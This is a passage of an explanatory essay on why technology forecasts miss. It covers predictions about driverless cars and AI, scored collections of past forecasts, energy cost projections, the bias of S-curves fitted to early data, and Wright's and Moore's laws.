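Self-driving cars were harder to build than the companies had expected, because a car has to cope with very rare situations and a mistake can kill someone. But deployment was slow even after the cars worked. Waymo has had to buy and equip vehicles, map streets and deal with regulators one city at a time. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, lost its California permit in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the next year. Mayland compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges, because capabilities build up well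 before anyone can use them on the roads.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, was one of the best-known sceptics. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions about driverless cars, AI and space travel, and promised to grade himself every New Year's Day until 2050. He was right that driverless cars would spread much more slowly than their makers claimed.

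But Brooks was too pessimistic on at least one point. He predicted that no big American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo opened one to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024. Under a strict definition it might not count, since Waymo's staff can remotely advise a car that has trouble, but passengers do travel with nobody at the wheel. Many of Brooks's predictions named a year before which something would not happen. Such a prediction can only fail by being too pessimistic, so a good score on a list of them doesn't show that the forecaster chose the right dates.

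### What AI leaders promised

Some prominent people in AI have overestimated its future general abilities or its effect on jobs. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's models, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Both deadlines have passed, and hospitals still employ radiologists and train new ones. Elon Musk wrote in December 2024 that AI would probably surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's introduction to LEAP. At the end of 2025, the best models failed at about half of the software tasks that took an expert five hours.

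AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades public predictions, had settled five by September 2026. It marked four as missed, including Hinton's and Musk's. The other two misses were Anthropic head Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and OpenAI head Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The one success was a prediction that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance in 2022.

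This is a small sample, and the site deliberately collects the loudest predictions. Altman's prediction is also hard to grade, because people can disagree about what it means for software to join a workforce. Still, all the misses were broad claims about human work or intelligence, while the success was a narrow claim about an examination.

### Does the target or the forecaster explain the direction?

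In these cases it is difficult to tell whether the errors depended on what people were forecasting or on who they were. Panels of outsiders made most of the forecasts that were too low, and executives with products to sell made many of those that were too high. Perhaps the outsiders would have been right about driverless cars in 2016, and the difference is due to salesmanship.

The two surveys that asked the same people several kinds of question suggest that errors also depend on what is being forecast. Neither group had a product to sell, but each erred in both directions. Participants in the 2022 tournament were too pessimistic about AI and too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture. The AI Digest respondents underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern.

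Forecasters have sometimes underestimated how fast people will adopt AI, as well as what it can do. The respondents' worst under-prediction was of revenue, which measures adoption because it depends on customers paying for the models. A customer can start using a language model over the internet in minutes, whereas each driverless taxi needs a vehicle, a mapped city and a permit. The International Energy Agency's errors split in a similar way, with projections that were too low for solar panels and too high for carbon capture.

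## Large collections of scored forecasts: is there a consistent direction?

Famous forecasts about aeroplanes, reactors, phones and AI missed in both directions, but they can't show which direction is more common because of survivorship bias and selective retelling. Suppose 50 forecasts about new technologies were too low and 50 were too high. If writers retell one in five of the low forecasts but only one in fifty of the high ones, readers will see ten that were too low and one that was too high.

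Forecasts about the same technology also tend to be wrong together, as those about AI in the 2022 tournament were, so fifty wrong forecasts about mobile phones aren't fifty independent errors.

Several researchers have tried to do better by scoring many forecasts from the same documents. Their results show the direction of the errors much less clearly than you would expect from so many forecasts.

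### Inventions expected by a certain year

In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002) checked the list in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, eight experts rated each forecast on a five-point scale. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was good enough, and about 45% passed. Cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business were among the best-rated forecasts, and human hibernation for months or years was the worst.

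About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were right, compared with fewer than half in the other fields. Albright attributes the difference to the fact that computers and communication equipment were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to follow.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, found a similar split. They took 81 forecasts about ground warfare, nearly all for 2020, from five sources, including a novel by a US Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists judged a forecast entirely true if any technologically developed country had tested a finished system, offered it for sale or used it experimentally. Partly true forecasts got partial credit. The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensors, electronic warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while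 those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65.

Both studies measured how often forecasters were right, not the direction of their errors. A forecast that an invention will exist by 2000 is correct whether the invention arrives in 1970 or 1999, and wrong only if it arrives after 2000 or never. The failures on Kahn and Wiener's list are therefore all over-predictions. Rodney Brooks's predictions that something would not happen before a given year can fail only if it happens earlier, so those failures are all under-predictions.

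A few of the military statements were negative, such as one that ground vehicles and aircraft would not carry laser weapons, but most had the same form as Kahn and Wiener's. Kott and Perconti also didn't count technologies that appeared without anyone predicting them, which they acknowledge is a serious limitation.

### Events that came early or late

Fye and colleagues (2013), whose project covered about 300 technology forecasts, found in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* that forecasters predicted events too late about as often as too early. Mullins (2018), a member of the same team, reached the same conclusion for forecasts made at least ten years ahead in a follow-up, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*.

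Mullins and her colleagues extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents, including UN population projections and NASA reports on space technology. They established the outcomes of 435, 128 of which concerned technology, and removed 12 outliers. They counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. About 36% of the remaining 423 forecasts succeeded.

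However, how early or late an event was can be calculated only after it happens. Mullins had dates for only 236 of the 423 forecasts, so the calculation excludes the other 187. The table omits two methods with fewer than ten dated events each, but its bottom row includes them.

| Forecasting method | Events with a date | Average timing error |
|---|---|---|
| Expert judgment | 19 | Forecast 6.3 years too late |
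| Mathematical models | 63 | 1.4 years too late |
| Scenarios and gaming | 64 | 0.8 years too late |
| Qualitative trends | 25 | 0.4 years too late |
| Quantitative trends | 52 | 0.6 years too early |
| All methods | 236 | About 1 year too late |

Anyone who studied only the predicted events that happened would conclude that experts underestimate technology. Mullins analysed 58 of the experts' forecasts, nearly all from a 1964 report by RAND, an American research organisation. The 19 events that happened came an average of 6.3 years sooner than the experts had expected, but the other 39 didn't happen. The experts were therefore too cautious about many of the developments that succeeded and too optimistic about two-thirds of the whole set.

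Even the 6.3 years may be partly an artefact. One 1964 forecast was that the military would be using a lightweight rocket weapon for individual soldiers by 1984, but the bazooka had existed since 1942. The researchers suspected that they were misreading such forecasts. Of the 12 outliers that Mullins removed, nine were events that came decades earlier than predicted, and five of those had supposedly happened before the forecast was written.

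If half of the 236 dated events came later than predicted, and all 187 others count as over-predictions, then about 72% of the forecasts were too optimistic. That is probably too high, because many of the forecasts concerned population or the economy, where an unrealised forecast may mean that something grew faster than expected. But the true figure for technology could easily be well above half, so the finding that errors are balanced is weak evidence against a bias. The result from Fye and colleagues has the same problem, because an event that hasn't happened has no timing error.

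### Successes that forecasters left out

In *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, Funk (2017) counted both failed predictions and missed successes. He studied 40 "breakthrough technologies" that MIT's magazine *Technology Review* chose in 2001 and from 2003 to 2005, expecting them to soon have a profound effect on the economy and people's lives. Seven were too vague to score. Of the other 33, only four had annual sales above $10 billion by about 2015, and 14 had sales below $100 million.

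Funk also found eight technologies that had passed $10 billion but never appeared on the magazine's list, including smartphones ($400 billion) and cloud computing ($175 billion). By his threshold, the magazine was too optimistic about 29 of the 33 technologies it chose and missed eight of the twelve large successes he identified.

This is some of the best evidence about early forecasts, because most of the technologies had small markets or none when the editors chose them. But the two kinds of error aren't quite comparable. The magazine could name only ten technologies a year, and leaving one off the list was not a forecast that it would fail. And Funk found the missed successes by searching the business press afterwards, so he could not say how many other technologies the editors had been right to ignore.

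A forecast's score also depends on when it is checked. Natural language processing, one of the choices for 2001, looked disappointing when Funk checked 14 years later, with sales of $1–5 billion. It looked very good by the end of 2025, when OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which all sell language models, had combined annualised revenue of about $30 billion.

### Costs of energy technologies

Cost forecasts avoid some of these problems because a forecaster has to give a number, and the outcome can fall on either side of it. The clearest evidence of a consistent direction comes from energy. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* checks forecasts starting from various past years against actual costs in 2019. Some came from expert elicitation, in which specialists estimate the probabilities of various costs, and others came from statistical models fitted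 to past data. The data included 25 sets of expert forecasts collected between 2007 and 2016, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*.

CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* reports that every forecasting method, whether expert or model-based, underestimated progress in almost all the energy technologies. The median forecasts were higher than the actual cost for five of six technologies. The models did better than the experts.

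The six technologies are not independent tests, though, because climate policies and market changes in the 2010s affected several of them at once, and the researchers scored all of them against the same year. The result also doesn't extend to every energy technology. *Informed investments in clean energy technologies* (Trancik, Baker and colleagues, 2025) notes that forecasters underestimated the improvement and spread of renewables but overestimated nuclear power and the capture of carbon dioxide from burning plant matter. The IEA's forecasts for solar panels, reactors and carbon capture erred in the same directions.

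### Overconfidence is a separate error

A forecaster can be overconfident without consistently forecasting too high or too low. Suppose someone gives an 80% range for each of 100 forecasts, meaning a range that should contain the outcome 80% of the time. If the ranges are well judged, about ten outcomes will fall below their ranges and about ten above.

| Outcomes below the range | Inside | Above | Diagnosis |
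|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 10 | No error |
| 25 | 50 | 25 | Ranges too narrow, no direction |
| 2 | 80 | 18 | Correct share inside, but forecasts too low |
| 5 | 50 | 45 | Ranges too narrow and forecasts too low |

Experts who forecast the cost and performance of technologies often give ranges that are too narrow, so outcomes fall outside them more often than they should. In one pilot study, forecasters who received briefings on policy, economic and social factors that might affect a technology gave wider ranges than forecasters who had no help. Wider ranges would reduce the number of surprises, but if the surprises all fall on one side, the forecaster also has to move the midpoint toward that side.

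The energy experts probably had both problems. Their median cost forecasts were mostly too high, and experts generally gave narrower ranges for 2030 than models did.

Kahn and Wiener were also overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with about 90–95% of the estimates behind their 100 forecasts, but only about 45% came true. We can't be quite certain that they meant to give a probability. Muehlhauser thinks they did, because they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would accept bets at odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1. The top of that range implies a probability of 83%, so the innovations on the main list should have been likelier than that. When every forecast on a list says that something will happen, overconfidence also shows up as over-prediction, so we can't separate the two errors using Albright's results.

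### Why the scores disagree so much

Kott and Perconti contrast their average of 0.76 with the 14% success rate that Fye and colleagues found for forecasts of 11 years or more (the rate was 38–39% for shorter horizons). Differences in scoring could explain much of this gap. Suppose someone in 1995 predicted a weapon for 2020 and an army had it by 2005. Kott and Perconti's judges would count the forecast as entirely true. Under the 30% rule, the weapon would have to appear between mid-2012 and mid-2027, so the forecast would fail for being too pessimistic.

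The grader's generosity can matter even more. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis put Ray Kurzweil's accuracy at 86%, counting 115 of his 147 predictions as correct and 12 as "essentially correct". A stricter critic checked the Wikipedia list Diamandis had cited and arrived at 7%. The same critic gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10%.

The choice of forecasters also affects these scores. The critic started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and people probably don't become well known as futurists by predicting that little will change. The economist Bryan Caplan got 100%, mostly by making conservative predictions and betting against other people's bold ones, so his score is weak evidence of how well he would do on harder questions.

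Many of Kurzweil's errors were over-predictions. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a full year. The actual rate at the time was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, and it never came close to what he predicted.

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How feasible is long-range forecasting?*, concluded that it is hard to learn much from old forecasting exercises. He had studied them for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, and commissioned Mullins's report. His main reasons were these:

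- Many forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 expected "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 but didn't say how accurate they had to be.
- Even a precise forecast may be impossible to check if nobody kept the right statistics.
- Forecasters rarely said how confident they were.
- There is usually no simple method to compare them with, so nobody knows how hard the questions were.
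- Forecasters often had little incentive to be accurate, since nobody had planned to check their answers.

He also doubted that results from one exercise would carry over to forecasts made by other people, with other methods, on other subjects. He advised against drawing major conclusions from Mullins's report, partly because it treats every forecast as a claim about when something will first happen.

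Some of these objections don't affect the direction of error. We can tell that a cost forecast was too high without knowing how confident the forecaster was. Vagueness does matter, because a generous reading can change when an event counts as having happened by decades. The 1964 RAND report also predicted a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. That forecast was about right or even too late if thousands of users count as wide access, but much too early if it takes billions.

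Different groups of forecasters may also lean in different directions. In *Futurism's Track Record*, Muehlhauser's impression is that educated opinion has almost always underestimated what would become feasible. He thinks futurists were much better on feasibility but often expected things too soon. *Past speculations of the future* (Doos, Packer and colleagues, 2016) cites an analysis of large technology surveys in Germany and Austria in the 1990s, in which the experts who rated themselves most knowledgeable tended to be the most optimistic. If groups do differ this way, a collection's average depends partly on whose forecasts its compilers chose to include.

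### What a test of the slow early phase would need

Most of these collections mix technologies at very different stages. Kahn and Wiener's list includes the use of computers in business, which was well under way in 1967, alongside human hibernation, which hasn't begun. Mullins recorded six characteristics of each forecast, such as its method and subject, but not how mature the technology was. So nobody can separate the early-stage forecasts and check whether they erred differently from the rest.

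To fill this gap, researchers would need to choose technologies before their outcomes are known and keep the failures in the sample. Gracia (2026), in *Sealed bets on emerging research topics*, has designed such a test for medical research. Every 30 June, a computer program selects twenty research topics as likely to grow. The list of candidates and the scoring rule are fixed in advance, and a digital fingerprint makes later changes to the picks detectable. A topic counts as taking off if the yearly number of publications on it triples within three years and reaches at least 100. It counts as failing if the number falls by 30% or more.

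Gracia works for the company that built the program and hasn't published how it works. Its good results on past data are weak evidence, because he knew the outcomes when he developed it. The design doesn't depend on the program, though, and his counts show why a study has to include failures. Of the topics he tracked, 1.4% took off and 9.4% failed. A forecaster who predicted that no topic would do either would be right about 89% of the time but miss every success. The share of failures also rose from 3.6% for topics picked in 2017 to 15.8% for those picked in 2022, so forecasts from a single year could give a misleading answer.

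A test for technologies would need some further features:

- **A measure of growth stage that people can observe at the time.** Since nobody knows the ceiling early on, researchers could record a technology's current share of the market it might take over, its recent growth rate and the years since its first sale.
- **Numerical forecasts with ranges.** Forecasters would estimate cost, performance and adoption at several horizons, so that they could be wrong in either direction.
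- **Simple comparisons.** Researchers would score the same questions with a forecast of no change and with an extension of the recent trend.
- **Two summaries of the errors.** They would report both how many forecasts were too low and how large the average error was, since the two can point in opposite directions.
- **A large sample.** If technologies took off as rarely as Gracia's research topics, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 14 successes and a sample of 100 only one or two.

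Such a test would take a long time. Gracia can score his first sealed lists in early 2029 because he counts publications over three years. Mobile phones took about twenty years to spread from their first commercial networks to most Americans, so a forecast made today at the start of a similar technology could not be fully scored until the 2040s.

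## Why curves fitted to early data go wrong

Researchers can test early forecasts much faster by simulating them. They invent a technology with a known ceiling, give a curve-fitting program only the early data, and compare its forecast with the rest of the curve. Human optimism or caution can't affect these forecasts, yet they are often still biased, usually too low.

### What early data leave open

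While a technology is far below its ceiling, the logistic formula is almost the same as

$y(t) \approx L\,e^{-k t_0}\,e^{kt}$

The growth rate $k$ determines how steeply the early data rise. The ceiling $L$ and the inflection point $t_0$ appear only together, in the product $L\,e^{-k t_0}$, so a change in one can offset a change in the other. If the growth rate is 0.3 a year, for example, you can double the ceiling and move the inflection point later by

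$\dfrac{\ln 2}{0.3} \approx 2.3 \text{ years}$

and the early curve will barely change.

In early data, only a slight slowing of growth distinguishes a logistic curve from an exponential one. When a technology on a logistic curve reaches 5% of its ceiling, it is 5% below where pure exponential growth would have taken it. If the yearly figures are typically off by 10%, the error is twice as large as this gap. Older data don't help much, because the gap was even smaller in earlier years.

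Early data can also mislead because different underlying conditions can produce the same early growth. Sandberg and colleagues simulated epidemics in a population split into groups of 10% and 90%, with different levels of immunity and incubation periods. Two quite different sets of assumptions produced the same number of cases for 18 days, after which the curves diverged sharply. The first buyers of a new technology may likewise differ from everyone else, and if they do, their behaviour is a poor guide to how many others will follow.

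### Wagenvoort's simulations

In his 2026 thesis, Wagenvoort simulated a technology with a growth rate of 0.3 a year, or about 35% annual growth in the early years. He added random errors of about 10% and fitted a logistic curve to 50 yearly observations, which is more than most forecasters of a new technology have. He repeated this 10,000 times for each stage of growth.

When the data ended at 5% of the true ceiling, the median fitted ceiling was only about 40% of the true one, and half of the fitted ceilings were between 20% and 55% of it. The median fit put the inflection point about 7 years ahead instead of 10. These errors are linked because a curve with 40% of the true ceiling has to reach its inflection point about 3 years earlier to match the same early data. The estimated growth rates were nearly right.

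The table compares the true curve with one that has the median fitted ceiling and inflection point.

| Years after the forecast | True level, % of ceiling | Forecast | Error factor, too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 7% | 1.1 |
| 5 | 18% | 14% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 50% | 28% | 1.8 |
| 15 | 82% | 37% | 2.2 |
| 20 | 95% | 39% | 2.4 |

The forecast looks fine for the first few years, but the fitted ceiling stays biased until the data cover 30–40% of the curve. This technology takes about another eight years to reach that point, and by then it has left its slow early phase.

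Wagenvoort offers this as a statistical explanation of Amara's law, but it fits the second half of the law better than the first. He writes that such forecasts slightly overestimate adoption in the near term, but the median fit in the table is a little low from the start, and he found almost no bias in the growth rate. The bias in these fits is also much too small to explain an error like the one the energy agency made by forecasting flat additions of solar power.

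### When the median is too low and the mean is too high

For these results, Wagenvoort used a method that suits the noise in his data. He converted each level $y$ into the logarithm of $y/(L-y)$, where $L$ is the ceiling. On a logistic curve this quantity rises in a straight line, so he chose the ceiling that made the line fit best. He also tried nonlinear least squares, a common method that minimises the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the original levels.

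Squaring the gaps gives most of the weight to the largest values. In this simulation, the level ten years before the end of the data is about a twentieth of the final level, so a 10% error in it counts only 1/400 as much as a 10% error in the last observation. In effect, a few recent points determine the fit, and their noise can easily hide the slight slowing that would reveal the ceiling.

With this method, the median fitted ceiling at 5% of the curve was about 0.7 of the true one, somewhat better than before. But the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.2 to 20 times the true ceiling, and the mean estimate was far too high. A fitted ceiling can't be lower than the level the technology has already reached, but it can be almost any amount higher. If the last few points happen to be high, the data show no slowing, and the fit may produce an enormous ceiling.

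Suppose nine fits put the ceiling at 0.7 times its true value and a tenth puts it at 50 times. The mean of the ten is then 5.6 times the true ceiling. A forecaster who averages many fits could therefore be far too optimistic, while one who relies on a single fit will more often be too pessimistic.

### How general is the bias?

Wagenvoort repeated the exercise with other kinds of noise and with the Gompertz curve, an S-curve that grows fastest at about 37% of its ceiling. Ceilings fitted to early data were again too low, though on the Gompertz curve the bias disappeared once the data reached about 20% of the ceiling. He concludes that the bias comes from the geometry of S-curves, not the details of the method.

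One of his own checks weakens this conclusion. He tried random errors that were a fixed percentage of the level and fitted the curve to the logarithm of the data. With errors of about 10%, the estimates were roughly unbiased even at an early stage, and he had to raise the errors to about 25% to produce a similar bias. But early in the curve, 10% errors are almost the same as those in his main simulation, so the difference in bias must come largely from how he fitted the curve. Early data always leave the ceiling very uncertain, but the size of the typical underestimate depends on the fitting method, so the figure of 0.4 is not a general rule.

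Other researchers have also found that fitted ceilings tend to be too low. Nearly thirty years earlier, Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, studied the Bass model, which marketing researchers use to forecast sales of new products. In its usual form, the number of new adopters in each period is

$\left(p + q\,\dfrac{N}{m}\right)(m - N)$

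where $N$ is the number of people who have already adopted, $m$ is the ceiling, $p$ measures how readily people adopt on their own, and $q$ measures how much they imitate others. In simulations that resembled real marketing problems, the fitted ceiling could be 20% too low and the estimate of imitation 30% too high.

They also fitted the model to data on twelve real innovations. The fitted ceiling was often close to the latest number of adopters, and it kept rising as they added more data. On average, when the number of adopters rose by 10%, the estimated ceiling rose by about 5%. At that rate, it would rise by about 40% each time the number of adopters doubled.

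Van den Bulte and Lilien blame the bias on data that vary too little to estimate so many unknowns. When they made the model more flexible for six innovations, the estimates drifted even more. They acknowledge that population growth or changing economic conditions could also cause drift. The true ceiling for mobile phones, for instance, surely rose as handsets became cheaper. A follow-up study, *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, found that the estimates could also drift in the opposite direction, depending on how lopsided the diffusion curve was.

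Sandberg and colleagues ran a small simulation with five noisy observations covering roughly the first quarter of a logistic curve. Their estimates of the ceiling averaged 0.88 times the true value when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 times when it was known. These are good results, but the researchers had assumed that the ceiling was between 0 and 2 times its true value, a range centred on the right answer.

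Sandberg and colleagues give two examples of ceilings that people expected too soon. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert correctly predicted that American oil production would peak around 1970, and that peak stood for several decades. He also expected world production to peak between 1985 and 2000, but it kept rising, as it did after many later forecasts of an imminent peak. In July 2020, researchers who had fitted a logistic curve to COVID-19 cases predicted a total of about 14 million infections worldwide. By the time Sandberg and colleagues wrote in 2021, the count was at least ten times as high. Part of the error came from later waves, which could not have been predicted by fitting a curve to the first.

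They advise treating a ceiling fitted before the inflection point as a lower bound, unless there is reason to expect growth to slow abruptly. *Forecasting* recommends trying several fits that weight the data points differently, because noisier data can lead the program to fit an even lower ceiling.

### Correcting for the bias

Wagenvoort developed a more elaborate correction. He estimates the growth rate and noise from the real data, uses them to simulate many curves, measures how far the fitted ceilings fall short of the true ones, and raises the original estimate accordingly. In his simulations, this raised the median ceiling estimated at 5% of the curve from 0.4 to about 1.0 times the true ceiling.

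The correction gave a forecast of 9,035 GW of solar capacity in 2030 when applied to solar power data up to 2024. This already looks much too high, because the world would need to add almost 1,400 GW a year from 2027 to 2030, about 2.5 times as much as BloombergNEF expects for 2026. Wagenvoort presented the forecast as a demonstration and warned that the correction works less well with noisy data. The solar data were about five times as noisy as the data in his main simulation.

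The correction also assumes that growth follows an S-curve to its end, as in the simulations. Even a disappointing technology that levels off smoothly at 2% of its market fits this assumption, and an early fit would probably underestimate its ceiling. But orders for American nuclear reactors stopped abruptly, and nothing in the early data showed where growth would end. The forecast for such a technology may already be too high, and raising the fitted ceiling would then make it worse.

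### The 120 technologies

Wagenvoort and colleagues tried to improve early forecasts by using the histories of their 120 mature technologies, which range from canals to mobile phones. A slightly lopsided S-curve fitted them better than the logistic curve:

$\dfrac{dy}{dt} = k\,y\left[1 - \left(\dfrac{y}{L}\right)^{\beta}\right], \qquad \beta \approx \dfrac{2}{3}$

If $\beta$ is 1, this is the logistic equation. With $\beta$ at two-thirds, growth slows earlier. At 5% of the ceiling it is already 14% slower than a pure exponential, compared with 5% on a logistic curve. Early data are therefore more useful for estimating the ceiling, provided the technology really follows this shape. The researchers combine each technology's data with what is typical of the others, and give a range of outcomes with a probability attached.

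They tested the method by forecasting from only the data available at earlier dates. The central forecasts were typically within a factor of two of the outcome, even when the technology was at only 5% of its ceiling and the forecast extended decades ahead. But because the database includes only nearly complete curves, survivorship bias could make the method look more accurate than it would be for new technologies in general. A forecaster also doesn't know whether a young technology has reached 5% of its ceiling or 50%.

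Their central forecast is that solar power will supply about 85 petawatt-hours (PWh, or trillion kilowatt-hours) a year in 2050, roughly as much as all the useful energy the world consumes today. That would be about 30 times what solar supplied in 2025 and require average growth of about 15% a year. The 90% range is 18 to 290 PWh, so the top is 16 times the bottom. In his thesis, Wagenvoort gives a wider range of 13 to 470 PWh.

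The method doesn't give high forecasts for every renewable technology. Its 90% range for wind in 2050 is 4 to 17 PWh, and the thesis gives a median of about 5 PWh, which is below many of the scenarios collected by the IPCC. For solar, the central forecast is higher than the most aggressive scenarios from the IPCC and the International Energy Agency. Wagenvoort and colleagues conclude that those scenarios are too pessimistic. They may be right, but 18 PWh is also within the range for solar, and that range should probably extend lower to allow for kinds of failure missing from the database.

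Whether technologies follow S-curves depends partly on what researchers measure. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006), in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that the spread of technologies doesn't follow a logistic curve when one measures how intensively people use them as well as how many have adopted them. Almost everyone in a country may own a phone while the data each person uses is still rising fast, so a ceiling on the number of owners can be a poor guide to total use.

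### Wright's law and Moore's law

Forecasts of cost don't need a ceiling. They mostly rely on one of two regularities. Moore's law began as Gordon Moore's prediction about how many transistors would fit on a chip, but researchers now use the name for any cost that falls by a constant percentage each year:

$p_t = p_0\,e^{\mu t}$

Here $p_t$ is the cost of a unit in year $t$, $p_0$ is the starting cost, and $\mu$ is negative if the cost is falling.

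Wright's law comes from a 1936 study of aeroplane production by Theodore Wright, who was not related to the brothers. It relates cost to cumulative production $X$ instead of time:

$p_t = p_0\left(\dfrac{X_t}{X_0}\right)^{\omega}$

Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by $2^{\omega}$. If the cost falls by 20% with each doubling, $\omega$ is about −0.32.

The two laws often give the same forecast. If cumulative production doubles every two and a half years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls by about 8.5% every year, the kind of steady decline that Moore's law describes. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) tested both laws on 51 products and technologies and found that they performed similarly. Cumulative production had usually grown at a fairly steady percentage rate, so the effect of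 experience was hard to separate from the passage of time.

In these tests, Lafond and colleagues based their Wright's law forecasts on actual future production, a figure no real forecaster would have. Suppose Wright's law holds exactly and costs fall by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, but a forecaster expects only an eighth of the production that actually happens. The forecast misses three doublings, so the predicted cost is almost twice the actual one, entirely because of the error in forecasting production.

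### Errors that grow with time

Most researchers used to fit Moore's law as a straight line through the logarithms of past costs. Farmer and Lafond instead treat it as a random walk with drift:

$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$

where $y_t$ is the logarithm of the cost, $\mu$ is the average yearly change (the drift), and $n_t$ is a random shock. Suppose a shortage of materials raises the cost of solar panels by 20% in one year. Under the straight-line model, the cost should soon return to its old trend. In the random walk, future declines start from the new, higher cost, so the effect of the shock never wears off. Later shocks add to it or partly cancel it.

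The average squared error of a forecast $\tau$ years ahead is then

$K^2\left(\tau + \dfrac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$

where $K$ is the typical size of a yearly shock and $m$ is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from getting the drift slightly wrong, and it takes over at long horizons because that mistake is repeated every year. The table assumes shocks of about 10% a year. About one forecast in three should miss by more than the factor shown.

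| Years ahead | Typical error factor with 5 past changes | With 20 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 2.7 | 1.9 |

A forecaster with a short record can therefore predict next year's cost well and the cost in twenty years badly, even without any bias. In the random walk model, a forecast is as likely to be double the actual cost as half of it. When Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies, it predicted the size of the errors well once they allowed part of each year's shock to carry over into the next.

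Because they had data on many technologies, they could also estimate how likely a price trend was to reverse. They gave only about a 5% chance that solar panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013, when the price was $0.82 per watt. Panels now cost well under a quarter of that.

### Statistical models against experts

*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) compared solar costs with 2,905 projections from nine teams using integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy, the energy system and the climate. On average, the teams projected that the cost of a complete solar installation would fall by 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, and no projection was for a fall of as much as 6% a year. The cost fell by 15% a year. After ten years, the average projected cost was about 3.9 times the actual cost, and even the most optimistic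 projection was at least 2.7 times the actual cost.

Extending the past trend would have done better. Solar panels had been getting cheaper by about 10% a year since 1980, and applying that rate to complete installations would have given a 2020 cost estimate 1.8 times too high. Way and colleagues report that a forecast published in 2010 using Wright's law was far more accurate than any of the models' projections.

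Many of the models used Wright's law too, but with added limits. Modellers set a floor below which costs could not fall, or capped how quickly people could install solar panels. They did this because a model in which cheaper solar power leads to more production, and more production lowers costs further, can otherwise produce implausibly fast growth. But actual costs have repeatedly fallen below the floors. The limits could only make the projections for solar more pessimistic, so they biased them in one direction, which random shocks would not do.

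Way and colleagues use a version of Wright's law that gives a range of outcomes. Earlier tests of the method covered 50 technologies and roughly 6,000 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, and the errors were about as large as predicted. But they also note that the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant. Carbon capture for oil recovery has not become cheaper in 50 years, and nuclear power has become more expensive. A forecaster therefore has to judge whether a new technology belongs to the minority that steadily improve, and a few years of early data may not be enough to tell.

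Experts have sometimes been too optimistic about costs. Farmer and Lafond cite evidence that forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. But *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, by Jing Meng and colleagues, found that statistical models did better than experts but were mostly too pessimistic as well. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a structural change across the energy sector, driven by policies and by social and market forces. That would explain why methods based on past rates of improvement made the same kind of error as the experts.

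Early in a technology's life, forecasters may have to ask experts because, as CMCC notes, there usually isn't enough data to fit a model. Even with some data, forecasters must decide what counts as experience. *The structure of technological learning* shows that the projected costs of machines that make hydrogen from water can differ materially depending on whether forecasters assume that experience with one design or in one region also lowers costs for other designs or regions.

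When cost data are scarce, forecasters can ask experts about a technology's design instead of its future cost. In a 2024 study described in *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues had experts rate how complex each component was and how much builders had to customise it. They then used the record of similar technologies to estimate how fast costs would fall with experience. For solar panels, onshore wind and plants that concentrate sunlight, 83–100% of the actual costs overlapped with the projected ranges. All three technologies already had long cost histories, so the test doesn't yet show how well the method works for a technology whose costs are still unknown.

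## Habits of judgment behind the errors

Modellers who assumed a minimum future cost for solar power relied on judgment as well as data. People who review missed forecasts keep finding the same few habits of reasoning behind such judgments. Psychologists have demonstrated two of these habits in experiments: people underestimate exponential growth and how long their own projects will take. People inferred most of the others after seeing the outcome, so the evidence for them is weaker.

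### Exponential growth bias

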